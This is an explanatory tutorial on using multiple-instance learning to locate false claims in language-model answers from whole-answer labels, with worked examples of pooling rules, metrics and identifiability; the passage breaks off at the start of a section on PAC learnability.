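# Locating the False Claim in a Long Answer from Whole-Answer Labels

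## The problem and its multiple-instance form

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) is machine learning from labels on groups of items, where the individual items have no labels. In many applications, the model must then score each item. The name comes from work on drug molecules in the 1990s, and medical imaging researchers later adopted the method. The labels have the same form when someone checks a long answer from a language model and records one verdict for all of it.

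Here is an invented answer to the question of who Marie Curie was:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She moved to Paris in 1891 and studied at the Sorbonne. She married Pierre Curie in 1897, and in 1898 the couple announced the discovery of polonium and radium. In 1903 she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. In 1911 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. During the First World War she organized mobile X-ray units, and she died in 1934.

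On a reasonable count, this answer makes ten claims: two about her birth, two about Paris, then the marriage, the discovery, the two prizes, the X-ray units and the year of death. All are true except the fifth, because the Curies married in 1895. Suppose the only record of this mistake is a note reading "contains an error". That note is a *response-level label*, a single verdict on the whole answer that doesn't show where the error is.

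In MIL terms the answer is a *bag* and each claim is an *instance*. *Positive* means bad here, as it does in a medical test: a positive instance is an error, and a positive bag is an answer that contains one. A *clean answer* is a negative bag. The usual link between the two levels is the *standard assumption*, under which a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is. With $y_i = 1$ for a false claim and $y_i = 0$ for a true one, the label of the Curie answer is

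$$Y = \max(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_{10}) = 1.$$

The *witness rate* is the share of instances in a positive bag that are themselves positive, so here it is one in ten.

Real witness rates are hard to infer from published figures. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of claims by the 2025 model o3 were incorrect and that 22.0% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim, with roughly nine claims per response. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about 70% of nine-claim responses would contain at least one. Part of the gap must arise because the 22.0% figure excludes responses with only minor errors. Part probably arises because errors cluster in the same responses, in which case flawed responses have a higher witness rate than one in nine.

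### What each label settles

A whole-answer label is much more informative when the answer is clean than when it contains an error. Ten claims that can each be true or false allow 1,024 combinations. A clean label leaves only one, so every claim can be labeled true, while an error label leaves 1,023. Even a reviewer who knew that there was exactly one error would still have ten candidates.

Most of the evidence about which claim is false comes from clean answers. If a second answer, about Pierre Curie, is labeled clean and mentions the physics prize he shared with his wife and Becquerel, the same claim in the first answer can be ruled out as the false one. Enough overlapping clean answers would rule out everything except the wedding date. Real answers rarely overlap this neatly, so a MIL model has to work with features of claims instead of the claims themselves. It learns which features appear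 in clean answers and gives high scores to those that distinguish the flawed ones.

A reviewer who reads until the first mistake knows where it is and could have marked it with almost no extra effort. Labels without a location come mostly from verdicts reached without close reading, as when a final number disagrees with an answer key, a program fails its tests, or a user complains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), for example, describes a test set of ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. The absence of a complaint is much weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nobody checked, while the standard assumption requires every claim in a clean answer to be true.

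### Molecules and slides

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, found this structure in drug design. Most drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a cavity on a much larger molecule, called the binding site. A small molecule changes shape as its internal bonds rotate, and usually only one or a few of its shapes fit. The laboratory can test the molecule but not its individual shapes. If the molecule binds, at least one shape fits, and if it doesn't, none of them do.

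Their analogy is a locksmith who has to work out what kind of key opens a supply room. The staff hand over whole key chains without pointing to the right key, and the locksmith can't try the door. An inactive molecule corresponds to the key chain of someone who works elsewhere, which has no key to that door. An older program, Meta-DENDRAL, had dealt with a similar ambiguity when it learned which bonds break inside a mass spectrometer from the fragments of whole molecules.

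The data came from published studies of synthetic musks, with human judges deciding which compounds smelled of musk. Dietterich and colleagues described each shape by 166 numbers, most of them distances from a central point to the molecule's surface. One data set had 92 molecules and 476 shapes, about five per molecule, and the other had 102 molecules and 6,598 shapes, about 65 per molecule. The second set was harder to learn from even though its labels were more reliable, which Dietterich and colleagues took as indirect evidence that having many unlabelled alternatives makes learning difficult. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) described the problem using positive and negative bags, and applied it to pictures of a person and choosing stocks as well as molecules.

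A pathology slide fits the same scheme. Software cuts the scanned slide into small square tiles. The slide is the bag, each tile is an instance, and either is positive if it contains tumour. The diagnosis gives one label for the whole slide. If the slide is free of tumour, so is every tile. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) point out in their survey, *Multiple Instance Learning*, that a model can train on images labelled only with the patient's diagnosis, which avoids the expense of having an expert annotate regions within each image.

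Carbonneau and colleagues describe Babenko's distinction between bags whose instances are alternative versions of one thing (the shapes of a molecule) and bags whose instances are parts of one thing (the segments of an image). Claims are parts of an answer, so text resembles a tissue slide more than a molecule. In one respect, though, text is harder than slides. Healthy tissue has a limited range of appearances, so a model can learn what normal looks like, but true statements have no common appearance, and "1897" looks as plausible as "1895". Any signal that separates true statements from false ones has to come from knowledge about the world, or from traces that the error left inside the language model that wrote the answer.

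### Where to cut the text

The instances in a chemist's bag are largely given, but in text someone has to choose them, and the choice changes the witness rate. The Curie answer has one false claim, with one wrong word, so its witness rate is 17% if the instances are its six sentences, 10% if they are its ten claims, and 1.3% if they are its 76 words.

The smallest common unit is the token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step. To detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported model outputs, Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, treat the response as the bag and its tokens as the instances. They take every token in a correct response as negative, and assume that only a few in an incorrect one are positive. The text is already split into tokens, which map exactly onto it,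 and each token comes with a hidden state, the list of numbers the model computed internally at that point.

The drawback is that a token isn't true or false by itself. "1897" is an error only as the date of this wedding. A token's hidden state also contains information about the tokens before it (context mixing), so a high score on one token may reflect a mistake several words earlier. A token-level set-up also doesn't guarantee token-level scores. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of detector. One scores each token and then pools the scores, which means combining them into one result. The other pools the token features first and scores the answer once, so it produces no separate score for each token.

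Spans are the next size up. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, chose entities such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries and a detector can score them while the model is still writing. A span can still be longer than its error. In their example, "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Entities also miss some mistakes altogether: an answer in which Curie *refused* the 1911 prize would have every name and date right. (The boundary is blurry in practice. Their own annotation pipeline sometimes marked broader fabricated details, such as a phrase placing someone at home in San Diego.)

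Sentences are easy to separate and show to a reader, but one sentence can contain several claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. The third sentence of the Curie answer, for example, contains a wrong wedding date and a correct discovery. A reader who is told that this sentence is suspect still has to find the false claim in it, but has much less to check than the whole answer.

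Min and colleagues broke the text into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one thing. This is close to what suits a human checker, who can check each statement against a reference source separately. Doing it by hand is expensive, at about $4 for each biography of the length they studied. Software can extract the claims instead, but it makes mistakes, and a claim it drops can never be identified as false. *VeriFact* (2025) therefore counts missing and incomplete facts, while arguing that fine-grained facts make precise error localization possible. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports that the source text entails 99% of the claims from its extractor, Claimify. Besides entailment, it tests whether the claims cover the checkable content and whether each keeps the context it needs. Extracted claims also lose their place in the original wording,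 which is the main reason Obeso and colleagues avoided them.

Some errors disappear when a text is split into claims. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) discusses a paragraph about Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in the paragraph, but some of the facts are about a football figure and others are about a swimmer of the same name. The paragraph is misleading even though it contains no false claim, so the standard assumption fails when the paragraph is split into atomic facts.

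For reasoning chains and agent runs, the natural instance is the step, which is a line of a derivation or one action by a program working through a task. The response-level label is then an *outcome label*, which records whether the final result was right. Steps mostly come already separated, and they are where a supervisor would want to intervene. But they depend on each other. Suppose the Curie answer had gone on to conclude that the couple had been married for about a year when they announced polonium. That conclusion is false, but it follows correctly from the false wedding date, so it is unclear whether to blame the first mistake or both. Biographies have a milder version of this problem. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a text were less accurate for all three systems they had people check, and they name error propagation as one likely cause.

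No unit is best in every respect. Claims are probably the best unit to give a human reviewer, and tokens the most convenient to train on. A system can use different units for these two jobs. Obeso and colleagues, for example, score tokens and then give each entity the highest score among its tokens.

### Detection and localization

*Detection* is deciding whether an answer contains an error, and *localization* is deciding which part of the answer is the error. An excellent detector can still be useless for localization, and the measure papers report most often covers only detection.

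That measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose a detector scores every claim in four answers, two flawed and two clean, and uses the highest claim score as the score of each answer. In the Curie answer, it gives 0.9 to the true claim about the chemistry prize and 0.2 to the wedding date. In the other flawed answer, the top score is 0.8, also for a true claim about a prize. The top scores in the clean answers are 0.4 and 0.3. The flawed answer scores higher in all four pairs of a flawed and a clean answer, so AUROC is 1.0. But a reviewer who checked the highest-scoring claim in each flawed answer would check a true statement both times.

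Training could easily produce such a detector. If many flawed training answers mentioned prizes and no clean one did, the labels would be consistent with treating any mention of a prize as suspect.

Carbonneau and colleagues make the same point geometrically, showing that two decision boundaries can both sort all the bags correctly while only one sorts the instances correctly. A model can also do well on instances and badly on bags. If each clean bag holds a hundred instances and the model wrongly flags one of them, it is right about 99% of the clean instances and wrong about every clean bag. Across the studies they review, the best method for bags is rarely the best for instances. *MEND* (2026) found a similar separation between detection and localization outside text, in world models (networks that predict how an environment will change). Detection was strongest where the environment was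 nearly deterministic, while localization was reliable in both environments tested because the errors were in a small subset of tokens.

What an AUROC measures therefore depends on the unit it is computed over. Niu and colleagues compute theirs over whole responses, so a high value is evidence that their detector can rank responses, but not that the tokens it selects are the wrong ones. Obeso and colleagues compute theirs over entities, which tests localization, at least among the entities they marked.

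Two other families of measure compare the marked text with a reference marking. *Exact span F1* counts a marked span as correct only if its boundaries match the reference exactly. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked spans that are correct) and recall (the share of reference spans found). Overlap measures give partial credit. The main overlap measure in Mu-SHROOM, a shared task on marking hallucinated spans in 14 languages, is intersection-over-union (IoU). *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry to the task, gives its formula as the number of characters that both markings cover divided by the number that at least one covers. *Character F1* is computed from precision and recall over characters instead of spans.

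Suppose the reference for the Curie answer marks only "1897". Three detectors that all flag the answer with the same confidence could then score as follows:

| Text the detector marks | Exact span F1 | Character F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1897" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "married Pierre Curie in 1897" | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| "Nobel Prize in Chemistry" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most reviewers would be happy with the second marking. Exact span F1 puts it level with the third, which is worthless.

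This happens with real annotations as well, because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Several people marked each output in the English Mu-SHROOM test set. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, scored each person as if they were a detector, against what most of the others had marked. The average person got an exact span F1 of 0.29, a character F1 of 0.65 and an IoU of 0.56. On data like these, a detector with an IoU of 0.5 is close to human agreement, though the same score would be poor if every error had one obvious boundary.

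Belikova and Rykov propose a more lenient measure, Span Coverage F1, which accepts any marking that lies fully inside a reference span. Under this measure, the human score rose from 0.41 against the majority's marking to 0.75 against everything that any of the other annotators had marked, while exact span F1 fell from 0.29 to 0.07. They also show that the measure is easy to game, because marking a single character in each reference span scores a perfect 1.0 while covering 3.1% of the marked text.

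IoU is undefined when neither the detector nor the reference marks anything, so clean answers need a separate convention. *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) sets IoU to 1.0 in that case. This is reasonable for a single answer, but it can make an average misleading. On a test set with 80 clean answers and 20 flawed ones, a program that never marks anything would score 0.80, though it would score zero if only the flawed answers were averaged.

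## How training turns one label into blame for each claim

Most MIL models for text begin with a claim scorer, which takes the features of one claim and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the model's probability that the claim is false. A pooling rule combines the claim scores into one score for the whole answer. Training adjusts the scorer to bring the answer score closer to the reviewer's verdict, and the pooling rule determines how much of the adjustment falls on each claim.

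The scorer gives claim $i$ a logit $s_i$, which can be any number, and the claim's score is $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$. Pooling the claim scores gives the answer score $P$. The usual loss $L$, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, is $-\log P$ for a flawed answer and $-\log(1-P)$ for a clean one. Each training step moves every logit in proportion to $-\partial L/\partial s_i$, the rate at which the loss falls as that logit rises. This rate is the push on the claim, and a positive push makes the claim more suspect. All the logits come from one set of parameters, so a push on one claim also moves claims with similar features in other answers.

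A shorter version of the Curie answer has four claims. Early in training, the scorer might give 0.05 to her birth in Warsaw, 0.10 to the move to Paris, 0.60 to the 1911 chemistry prize and 0.30 to the wedding in 1897. Only the wedding date is wrong, but the prize claim, which is true, has the highest score.

### Noisy-or

Noisy-or treats each claim as a separate chance of error. The answer is clean only if every claim is true, so its error probability is

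$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) = 1 - 0.95 \cdot 0.90 \cdot 0.40 \cdot 0.70 \approx 0.761.$$

Now suppose the reviewer has labelled the answer flawed. Raising $s_i$ shrinks the factor $1-p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$. Multiplying by the other factors shows that $P$ rises at the rate $p_i(1-P)$. The loss is $-\log P$, so the push is this rate divided by $P$:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = p_i\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right) \approx 0.315\,p_i.$$

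The four pushes are 0.016, 0.031, 0.189 and 0.094. The claim about the prize gets 57% of the total and the claim about the wedding gets 29%, in proportion to their current scores.

If the reviewer labelled the answer clean, the loss splits into a separate term $-\log(1-p_i)$ for each claim, and the push on each claim is $-p_i$. That is $-0.60$ for the prize claim and $-0.30$ for the wedding claim. Each claim gets the same push as if someone had checked it and labelled it true.

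Viola, Platt and Zhang (2005), in *Multiple Instance Boosting for Object Detection*, derived these weights for a system that finds people in pictures of conference rooms. They split the weight of each instance in a positive bag into two factors. The first, $1/P - 1$, is the same for every instance in the bag and shrinks as the bag score $P$ approaches 1. The second, $p_i$, is the instance's own score. They observe that the instances with the highest scores come to dominate later learning.

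Training therefore reinforces early guesses. If training continued on the four-claim answer alone, and each logit could move independently, the prize's score would reach 0.95 by the time the wedding's had reached 0.63, with Paris at 0.14 and Warsaw at 0.06. The wedding's score would rise but never overtake the prize's. Viola and colleagues also tried an older rule, Integrated Segmentation and Recognition, which divides a fixed amount of weight among instances according to their odds, $p_i/(1-p_i)$. This rule would favor the prize even more, giving it 72% of the push.

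Only other answers can correct the mistake. If a clean answer mentions the same prize and the scorer again gives it 0.60, the push on it is −0.60, about three times as large as the +0.189 push from the flawed answer. At these scores, the prize's score falls unless the prize appears more than three times as often in flawed answers as in clean ones. The wedding date should keep its score if clean answers never contain it.

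Noisy-or has a more serious problem with long answers, because many low scores combine into a high one. In *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained a speech recognizer using only lists of which speech sounds occurred in each recording. For one sound that did occur, the scorer gave about 0.02 to each of 130 short frames of audio. Noisy-or combined these into a recording score of about 0.93, which left little error for training to correct, although no frame looked positive. Similarly, if a detector gave 0.03 to each of the 76 words in the full Curie answer, the answer score would be 0.90 and no word would stand out.

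Noisy-or also assumes that instances are independent, but neighbouring frames aren't. In one example, the max-pooling system wrongly reported a sound over seven consecutive frames. The loss was about 15.5 under max pooling, but noisy-or would treat this one mistake as seven and give a loss of at least 48. The noisy-or system learned to keep its scores low. Its error rate on speech sounds was 91.5%, against 40.7% with max pooling. On a second task, recognizing vehicle and warning sounds, the two rules identified which sounds a clip contained about equally well, but noisy-or was again worse at identifying when they occurred. Wang and colleagues conclude that noisy-or suits only small bags. It is probably usable for ten claims, but it isn't usable for hundreds of tokens.

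### Maximum, top-k and mean

The table gives the push on each claim of the four-claim answer when that answer is labeled "flawed". Max pooling takes the highest claim score as the answer score, which applies the standard assumption directly to scores. Top-k pooling averages the $k$ highest scores, and mean pooling averages all of them. Linear softmax, in the last row, is an average that weights each claim's score by the score itself.

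| Rule | Answer score | Warsaw (0.05) | Paris (0.10) | Prize (0.60) | Wedding (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-or | 0.76 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Top-2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| Mean | 0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Linear softmax | 0.44 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.39 | +0.07 |

Max pooling puts all the blame on the claim about the prize, so the scorer learns nothing about the wedding claim. If the answer had contained two false claims, training would have raised the score of only the higher-scoring one, and once that score was high, almost no loss would remain to correct the other. McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018) point out in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* that this problem is worst at the start of training, when scores are essentially random. Each update then depends on one arbitrarily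 chosen instance, and the outcome can depend on the model's initial settings.

Top-k pooling spreads each update over the $k$ highest-scoring claims. HaMI, the token-level detector of Niu and colleagues, pools its token scores this way. But $k$ is hard to choose. If an answer has one error and $k$ is 2, every update on it raises the suspicion score of at least one true claim. *Multi-Instance Multi-Scale CNN for Medical Image Classification* (2019) makes the choice of $k$ matter less by learning a separate weight for each rank, though it pools image features instead of scores.

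Mean pooling dilutes a rare error. If the scorer were perfect on the ten-claim Curie answer, giving 1 to the wedding date and 0 to the other nine claims, the mean would be 0.10, close to the score of an answer with no false claims. The answer score can get close to 1 only if the scores of the nine true claims rise too. Viola and colleagues reject mean pooling for this reason when positives are rare, and *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) makes the same objection for large pathology slides, where healthy tiles can outweigh a few diseased ones. It adds that max pooling has the opposite weakness, because one healthy tile with a high score is enough to make the whole slide look diseased.

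Results on sound recordings fit this account fairly well. In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained on about 50,000 ten-second clips labelled only with the sounds they contained, then tested whether the model could find the seconds in which each sound occurred. Max pooling had the best precision (49%) but found only 28% of the positive seconds. Mean pooling found 49% of them, with 36% precision. Linear softmax was in between on both, with 46% precision and 42% recall, and had the best F1. Linear softmax can lower the scores of the less suspect instances in a positive bag while raising the others, as in the last row of the table.

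The ranking was less clear when they trained on two million clips. Mean pooling had the highest localization F1 (46.8%, against 45.4% for linear softmax), but it still raised so many false alarms that its error rate, which counts both misses and false alarms, was above 100%. These results may not carry over directly to text, because a siren lasts for many frames while a flawed answer may contain a single wrong date. For answers, max pooling's low recall probably matters less and mean pooling's false alarms probably matter more.

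Another compromise is exponential softmax, which weights each score by $e^{p_i}$. McFee and colleagues show that it approaches the plain mean as bags grow. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no instance in a bag of $m$ can have a weight above $e/(e+m-1)$, which is 23% for ten claims but 3.5% for 76 words. They instead weight by $e^{\alpha p_i}$ and let training choose $\alpha$, where 0 gives the mean and very large values approach the maximum.

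Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, apply the same kind of weighting to reasoning chains, with a temperature set by hand. A high temperature makes the rule more like the mean and risks blaming correct steps that often appear in flawed chains. A low one makes it more like the maximum and gives a second error little or no training signal. They chose the temperature for localization using part of a benchmark that marks the first wrong step, because outcome labels don't show which setting finds the error. Anyone with only response-level labels would likewise need at least a small set of answers with marked errors to choose a pooling rule.

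### Guess, retrain, repeat

An older family of methods assigns blame outright instead of dividing it. Andrews, Tsochantaridis and Hofmann (2002), in *Support Vector Machines for Multiple-Instance Learning*, adapted the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups of points. Their mi-SVM method, applied to answers, works as follows:

1. Label every claim in a flawed answer false, and every claim in a clean answer true.
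2. Train an ordinary classifier on these labels.
3. Relabel the claims in flawed answers according to the classifier. If it considers every claim in a flawed answer true, mark the most suspect one false anyway.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

Step 3 keeps the guesses consistent with the standard assumption, but they can still be wrong. Suppose that after the first round the classifier ranks the four claims as in the running example and labels only the prize false. The next round then treats the wedding date, which is actually false, as an example of a *true* claim, so training lowers its estimated probability of being false. With noisy-or, training at least kept raising that probability.

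A variant called MI-SVM selects only the most suspect claim from each flawed answer and ignores the rest. Errors it misses don't harm the classifier, but they don't improve it either. Andrews and colleagues recommend mi-SVM for classifying instances (here, claims) and MI-SVM for classifying bags (whole answers). Both methods can get stuck in a solution that no single round of relabelling improves, and Andrews and colleagues saw signs of this when they changed how many labels each round updated.

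*EM-DD* (Zhang and Goldman, 2001) makes a similar selection but looks for a single target point in feature space. A good target is close to at least one instance from each positive bag and far from the instances in negative bags. The method alternates between picking the instance in each bag most likely to be responsible for the bag's label, given the current target, and moving the target to fit the chosen instances. Because the outcome depends on the first guess, the method repeats the search from many instances in positive bags and keeps the best result.

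When a method keeps the best of many runs, its reported accuracy can depend on which data is used to choose that run. Zhang and Goldman reported 96.8% and 96.0% accuracy on the two musk data sets. Andrews and colleagues noticed that the published procedure appeared to use the test data to choose among runs, and they got 84.8% and 84.9% after correcting this. Even a fair choice based on bag labels would reward only detection. Carbonneau and colleagues list EM-DD, MI-SVM and Viola and colleagues' method among those that can learn a poor boundary between instances because they optimize accuracy on bags.

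Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, try to avoid this by estimating the error on individual claims directly. Their method first counts every claim in every answer as false, then uses the claims in clean answers to subtract the part of the loss due to true claims. This requires knowing the overall share of true claims. It also assumes that true claims in flawed answers resemble those in clean answers, which fails if, for example, flawed answers are mostly about obscure people. If the loss has no upper limit, a flexible model can also overfit the clean answers and drive the estimate far below zero, as Peng and Zhang saw in their experiments.

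### Attention weights

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, let the model learn the pooling rule. Each claim has a feature vector $h_i$, and the model takes a weighted average of the vectors:

$$z = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\right)}.$$

The matrix $V$ and the vector $w$ form a small neural network that gives each claim a number, and the exponentials turn these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. A classifier then computes the answer score from $z$. Training adjusts $V$, $w$ and the classifier together, using only the answer labels. (A gated version multiplies the $\tanh$ term by a second learned term, because $\tanh$ is almost a straight line near zero and may not capture complicated relations.)

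A high attention weight doesn't necessarily mean that a claim is false. Ilse and colleagues hope that high weights will fall on the positive instances, here the false claims, but they say the attention network doesn't provide scores as an instance classifier does and call it a proxy. The weights sum to 1 in every answer, including clean ones, so in a clean answer with ten claims, at least one claim must have a weight of 0.10 or more.

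A weight also doesn't show direction, only how much a claim's features influence the verdict. Suppose the classifier is linear, so that each claim contributes its weight times a value $v_i$, where positive values favour "flawed". Say Warsaw has a weight of 0.6 and a value of −1, the wedding has a weight of 0.2 and a value of +8, and the other two claims have values of zero. The total is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0, so the wedding tips the verdict towards "flawed". But a heatmap of the weights would highlight Warsaw, which counted in the answer's favour. Multiplying each weight by its value gives a better guide to blame, but this only works cleanly if the classifier is linear.

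Attention reinforces early guesses too. In the linear case, changing the attention number of claim $i$ changes the answer's logit at the rate $a_i(v_i - \bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the values. A flawed label therefore moves attention towards claims whose values are already above average, and fastest where attention is already high. Du, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space*, prove a similar result for more than two classes. They also trained an attention model and a large image network together on bags of photographs, so the features changed during training as well. Accuracy on single photographs began above chance, because the image network was pretrained, and then fell to chance.

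Clean answers create a different problem, because training can move attention away from a high-scoring claim rather than lower its score. Wang and colleagues studied a version of attention that averages instance scores instead of feature vectors. With equal weights, the four-claim answer has a score of 0.26. If its label were "clean", training could correctly lower the prize's score, or it could move all the attention to Warsaw, which would lower the answer's score to 0.05 but leave the prize's at 0.60. Wang and colleagues found this problem in a recording that contained a bicycle but no bus. The model correctly reported no bus in the recording as a whole because its attention was on a moment with a low bus score, but several other moments had bus scores high enough to count as detections.

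### Pooling features before scoring

Attention over features is one of several methods that pool features across the response and then score the result once. Fujikawa and Sato use a simple method of this kind, in which a shared layer computes a list of features for each token, the detector takes each feature's highest value across the response, and a linear layer scores the resulting list.

An invented example with two features shows why there is no separate score for each claim. Suppose the wedding claim has features (4, 1), the claim about the move to Paris has features (1, 3), and the final logit is the sum of the features minus 5. Taking the maximum of each feature gives (4, 3), so the logit is 2 and the answer's error probability is 0.88. If the same formula scored the claims separately, the wedding would get 0.50 and Paris 0.27. The answer's higher probability comes from combining the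 wedding's 4 with Paris's 3, and neither claim has both values.

One could still run each claim through the final layer, or trace each feature back to the claim that supplied it. But the layer received only pooled features during training, so its outputs for single claims were never checked. McFee and colleagues make this point about attention, noting that when the last stage is nonlinear, its output for the average has no direct relation to its outputs for the individual instances. Tracing the features back shows which claims the evidence came from, but as with attention weights, this measures influence, not the probability that a claim is false.

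These methods have good uses in detection. Ilse and colleagues cite earlier work that favours pooling features for classifying bags, because a scorer trained without instance labels may be inaccurate and pass its errors on to the bag's classification. Taking the maximum also preserves rare signals. Fujikawa and Sato prove a lower bound on how much larger the training signal is under max pooling than under averaging, and the advantage grows as features become rarer. If every relevant feature were active on just one of the 76 words in the Curie answer, the gradient would be 76 times as large with max pooling as with averaging.

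### Context mixing

All the rules so far assume that a claim's score is about that claim, but this is only partly true in a detector that reads a language model's hidden states. Most language models today are transformers, which process text in layers. At each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every token's state with information from other tokens. (Attention pooling is a separate step that happens once, after the states exist.) *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) studies this mixing between tokens and warns that self-attention weights alone don't show how much mixing occurs, because other parts of each layer also affect the result.

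*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that, from the third layer on, self-attention strongly mixes information across tokens, but a token was generally still the largest contributor to its own state. Even when other tokens had contributed more, it was often still possible to tell which token a state belonged to. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measures the balance by dividing the size of the contribution from other tokens by the sum of that and the size of the token's own contribution. The ratio is near 0 when the state is mostly the token's own and near 1 when it is mostly context.

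In a model that generates text, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The state at the full stop after "1897" can contain evidence that the date is wrong, and so can states in the next sentence. The state just before "1897" is used to predict the next token, so it may contain signs of uncertainty, even though it can't contain the date itself. A high score can therefore fall just before the error or well after it.

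The answer label does not correct this. Under maximum, top-k, mean or noisy-or pooling, a detector that gives 0.99 to "1897" and 0.01 to every other token has the same answer score, and therefore the same loss, as one that gives 0.99 to the final full stop and 0.01 to everything else. Training will favour whichever is easier to learn. That may well be the detector that scores the last token highly, because that token's position is predictable and its state can contain information from the whole answer.

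Jia and colleagues ran into an extreme case. Their instances are partial reasoning chains, each containing all the steps up to a certain point, so later instances include the earlier ones. When they trained with max pooling, the model soon made meaningful predictions only for the complete chain and gave every earlier instance the same trivial value. They expect attention pooling to be prone to the same failure, because all the attention can go to the last instance. Their softmax weighting gives every partial chain some weight, which makes this failure less likely.

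Sharing information between instances can also help. In the speech experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which passes information along the recording, with max pooling, and it still learned to mark where each sound started and stopped. They argue that the recurrent network spreads the training signal from the one selected frame to its neighbours. Sharing information over a short distance may do little harm if the goal is to find the right sentence.

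Running each claim through the language model separately prevents other claims from affecting its score, but the model then lacks context from the rest of the answer, such as who "she" is. Rewriting each claim so that it makes sense alone solves that problem. However, the hidden states then come from reading the rewritten claim, so they lose any trace of uncertainty from when the model wrote the original answer.

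## Theory: when whole-answer labels can identify the false claim

Pooling rules divide blame among claims in different ways, but they are all trained on the same labels, and sometimes those labels fit more than one account of which claim is false. The Curies married in Sceaux, a town just south of Paris. Suppose that the training answers giving the wedding year as 1897 are all labeled "flawed", and that all of them mention Sceaux while no other answers do. The labels would be the same whether the year, the town, or both were false, so adding more answers of the same kind, however many, wouldn't help identify the false claim.

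Statisticians call something identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Here, the false claim isn't identifiable. Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, give the example of learning what a spoon looks like from photographs labelled only "spoon" or "no spoon". If spoons and forks always appear together, you can't tell from the labels which object is the spoon. Photographs of a fork alone would resolve the ambiguity. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, describe a simpler case. If every bag (a labelled group of instances) contains both a positive and a negative instance, every bag is positive, and the labels contain no information about the instances.

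Breaking the tie therefore requires something besides the labels. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) treats the standard assumption as one of several extra assumptions that could make instance labels recoverable, but that assumption isn't enough in the Sceaux case. *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) similarly concludes that identifying the hidden factors behind an instance's label requires auxiliary information about how the bags and their instances arose. Neither the bag labels nor the standard assumption can supply that information.

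Perfect overlap is probably rare in real answers, but partial overlap must be common, and it causes a similar problem when data is limited. Suppose 95% of a model's answers about little-known chemists contain an error, compared with 20% of its answers about famous ones. If a true claim appears in 20 answers about little-known chemists, and the answers are independent, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that all 20 contain an error, in which case the labels provide no evidence that the claim is true. For a true claim in 20 answers about famous chemists, the chance is about one in 100 trillion.

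In practice, a scorer works with features of claims, and obscurity is an easy feature to learn. If half of the answers are about little-known chemists, a detector that gives every claim about them a high score and every other claim a low score has an AUROC of 0.88 for whole answers, even though it doesn't distinguish false claims from the true ones in the same answer. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) warns that MIL models are prone to shortcuts, especially with few labelled bags.

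### When instance labels are learnable

Most of the theory uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework. Roughly, a problem is learnable in this framework if a learner with a reasonable number of examples is likely to find a rule with a low error rate.

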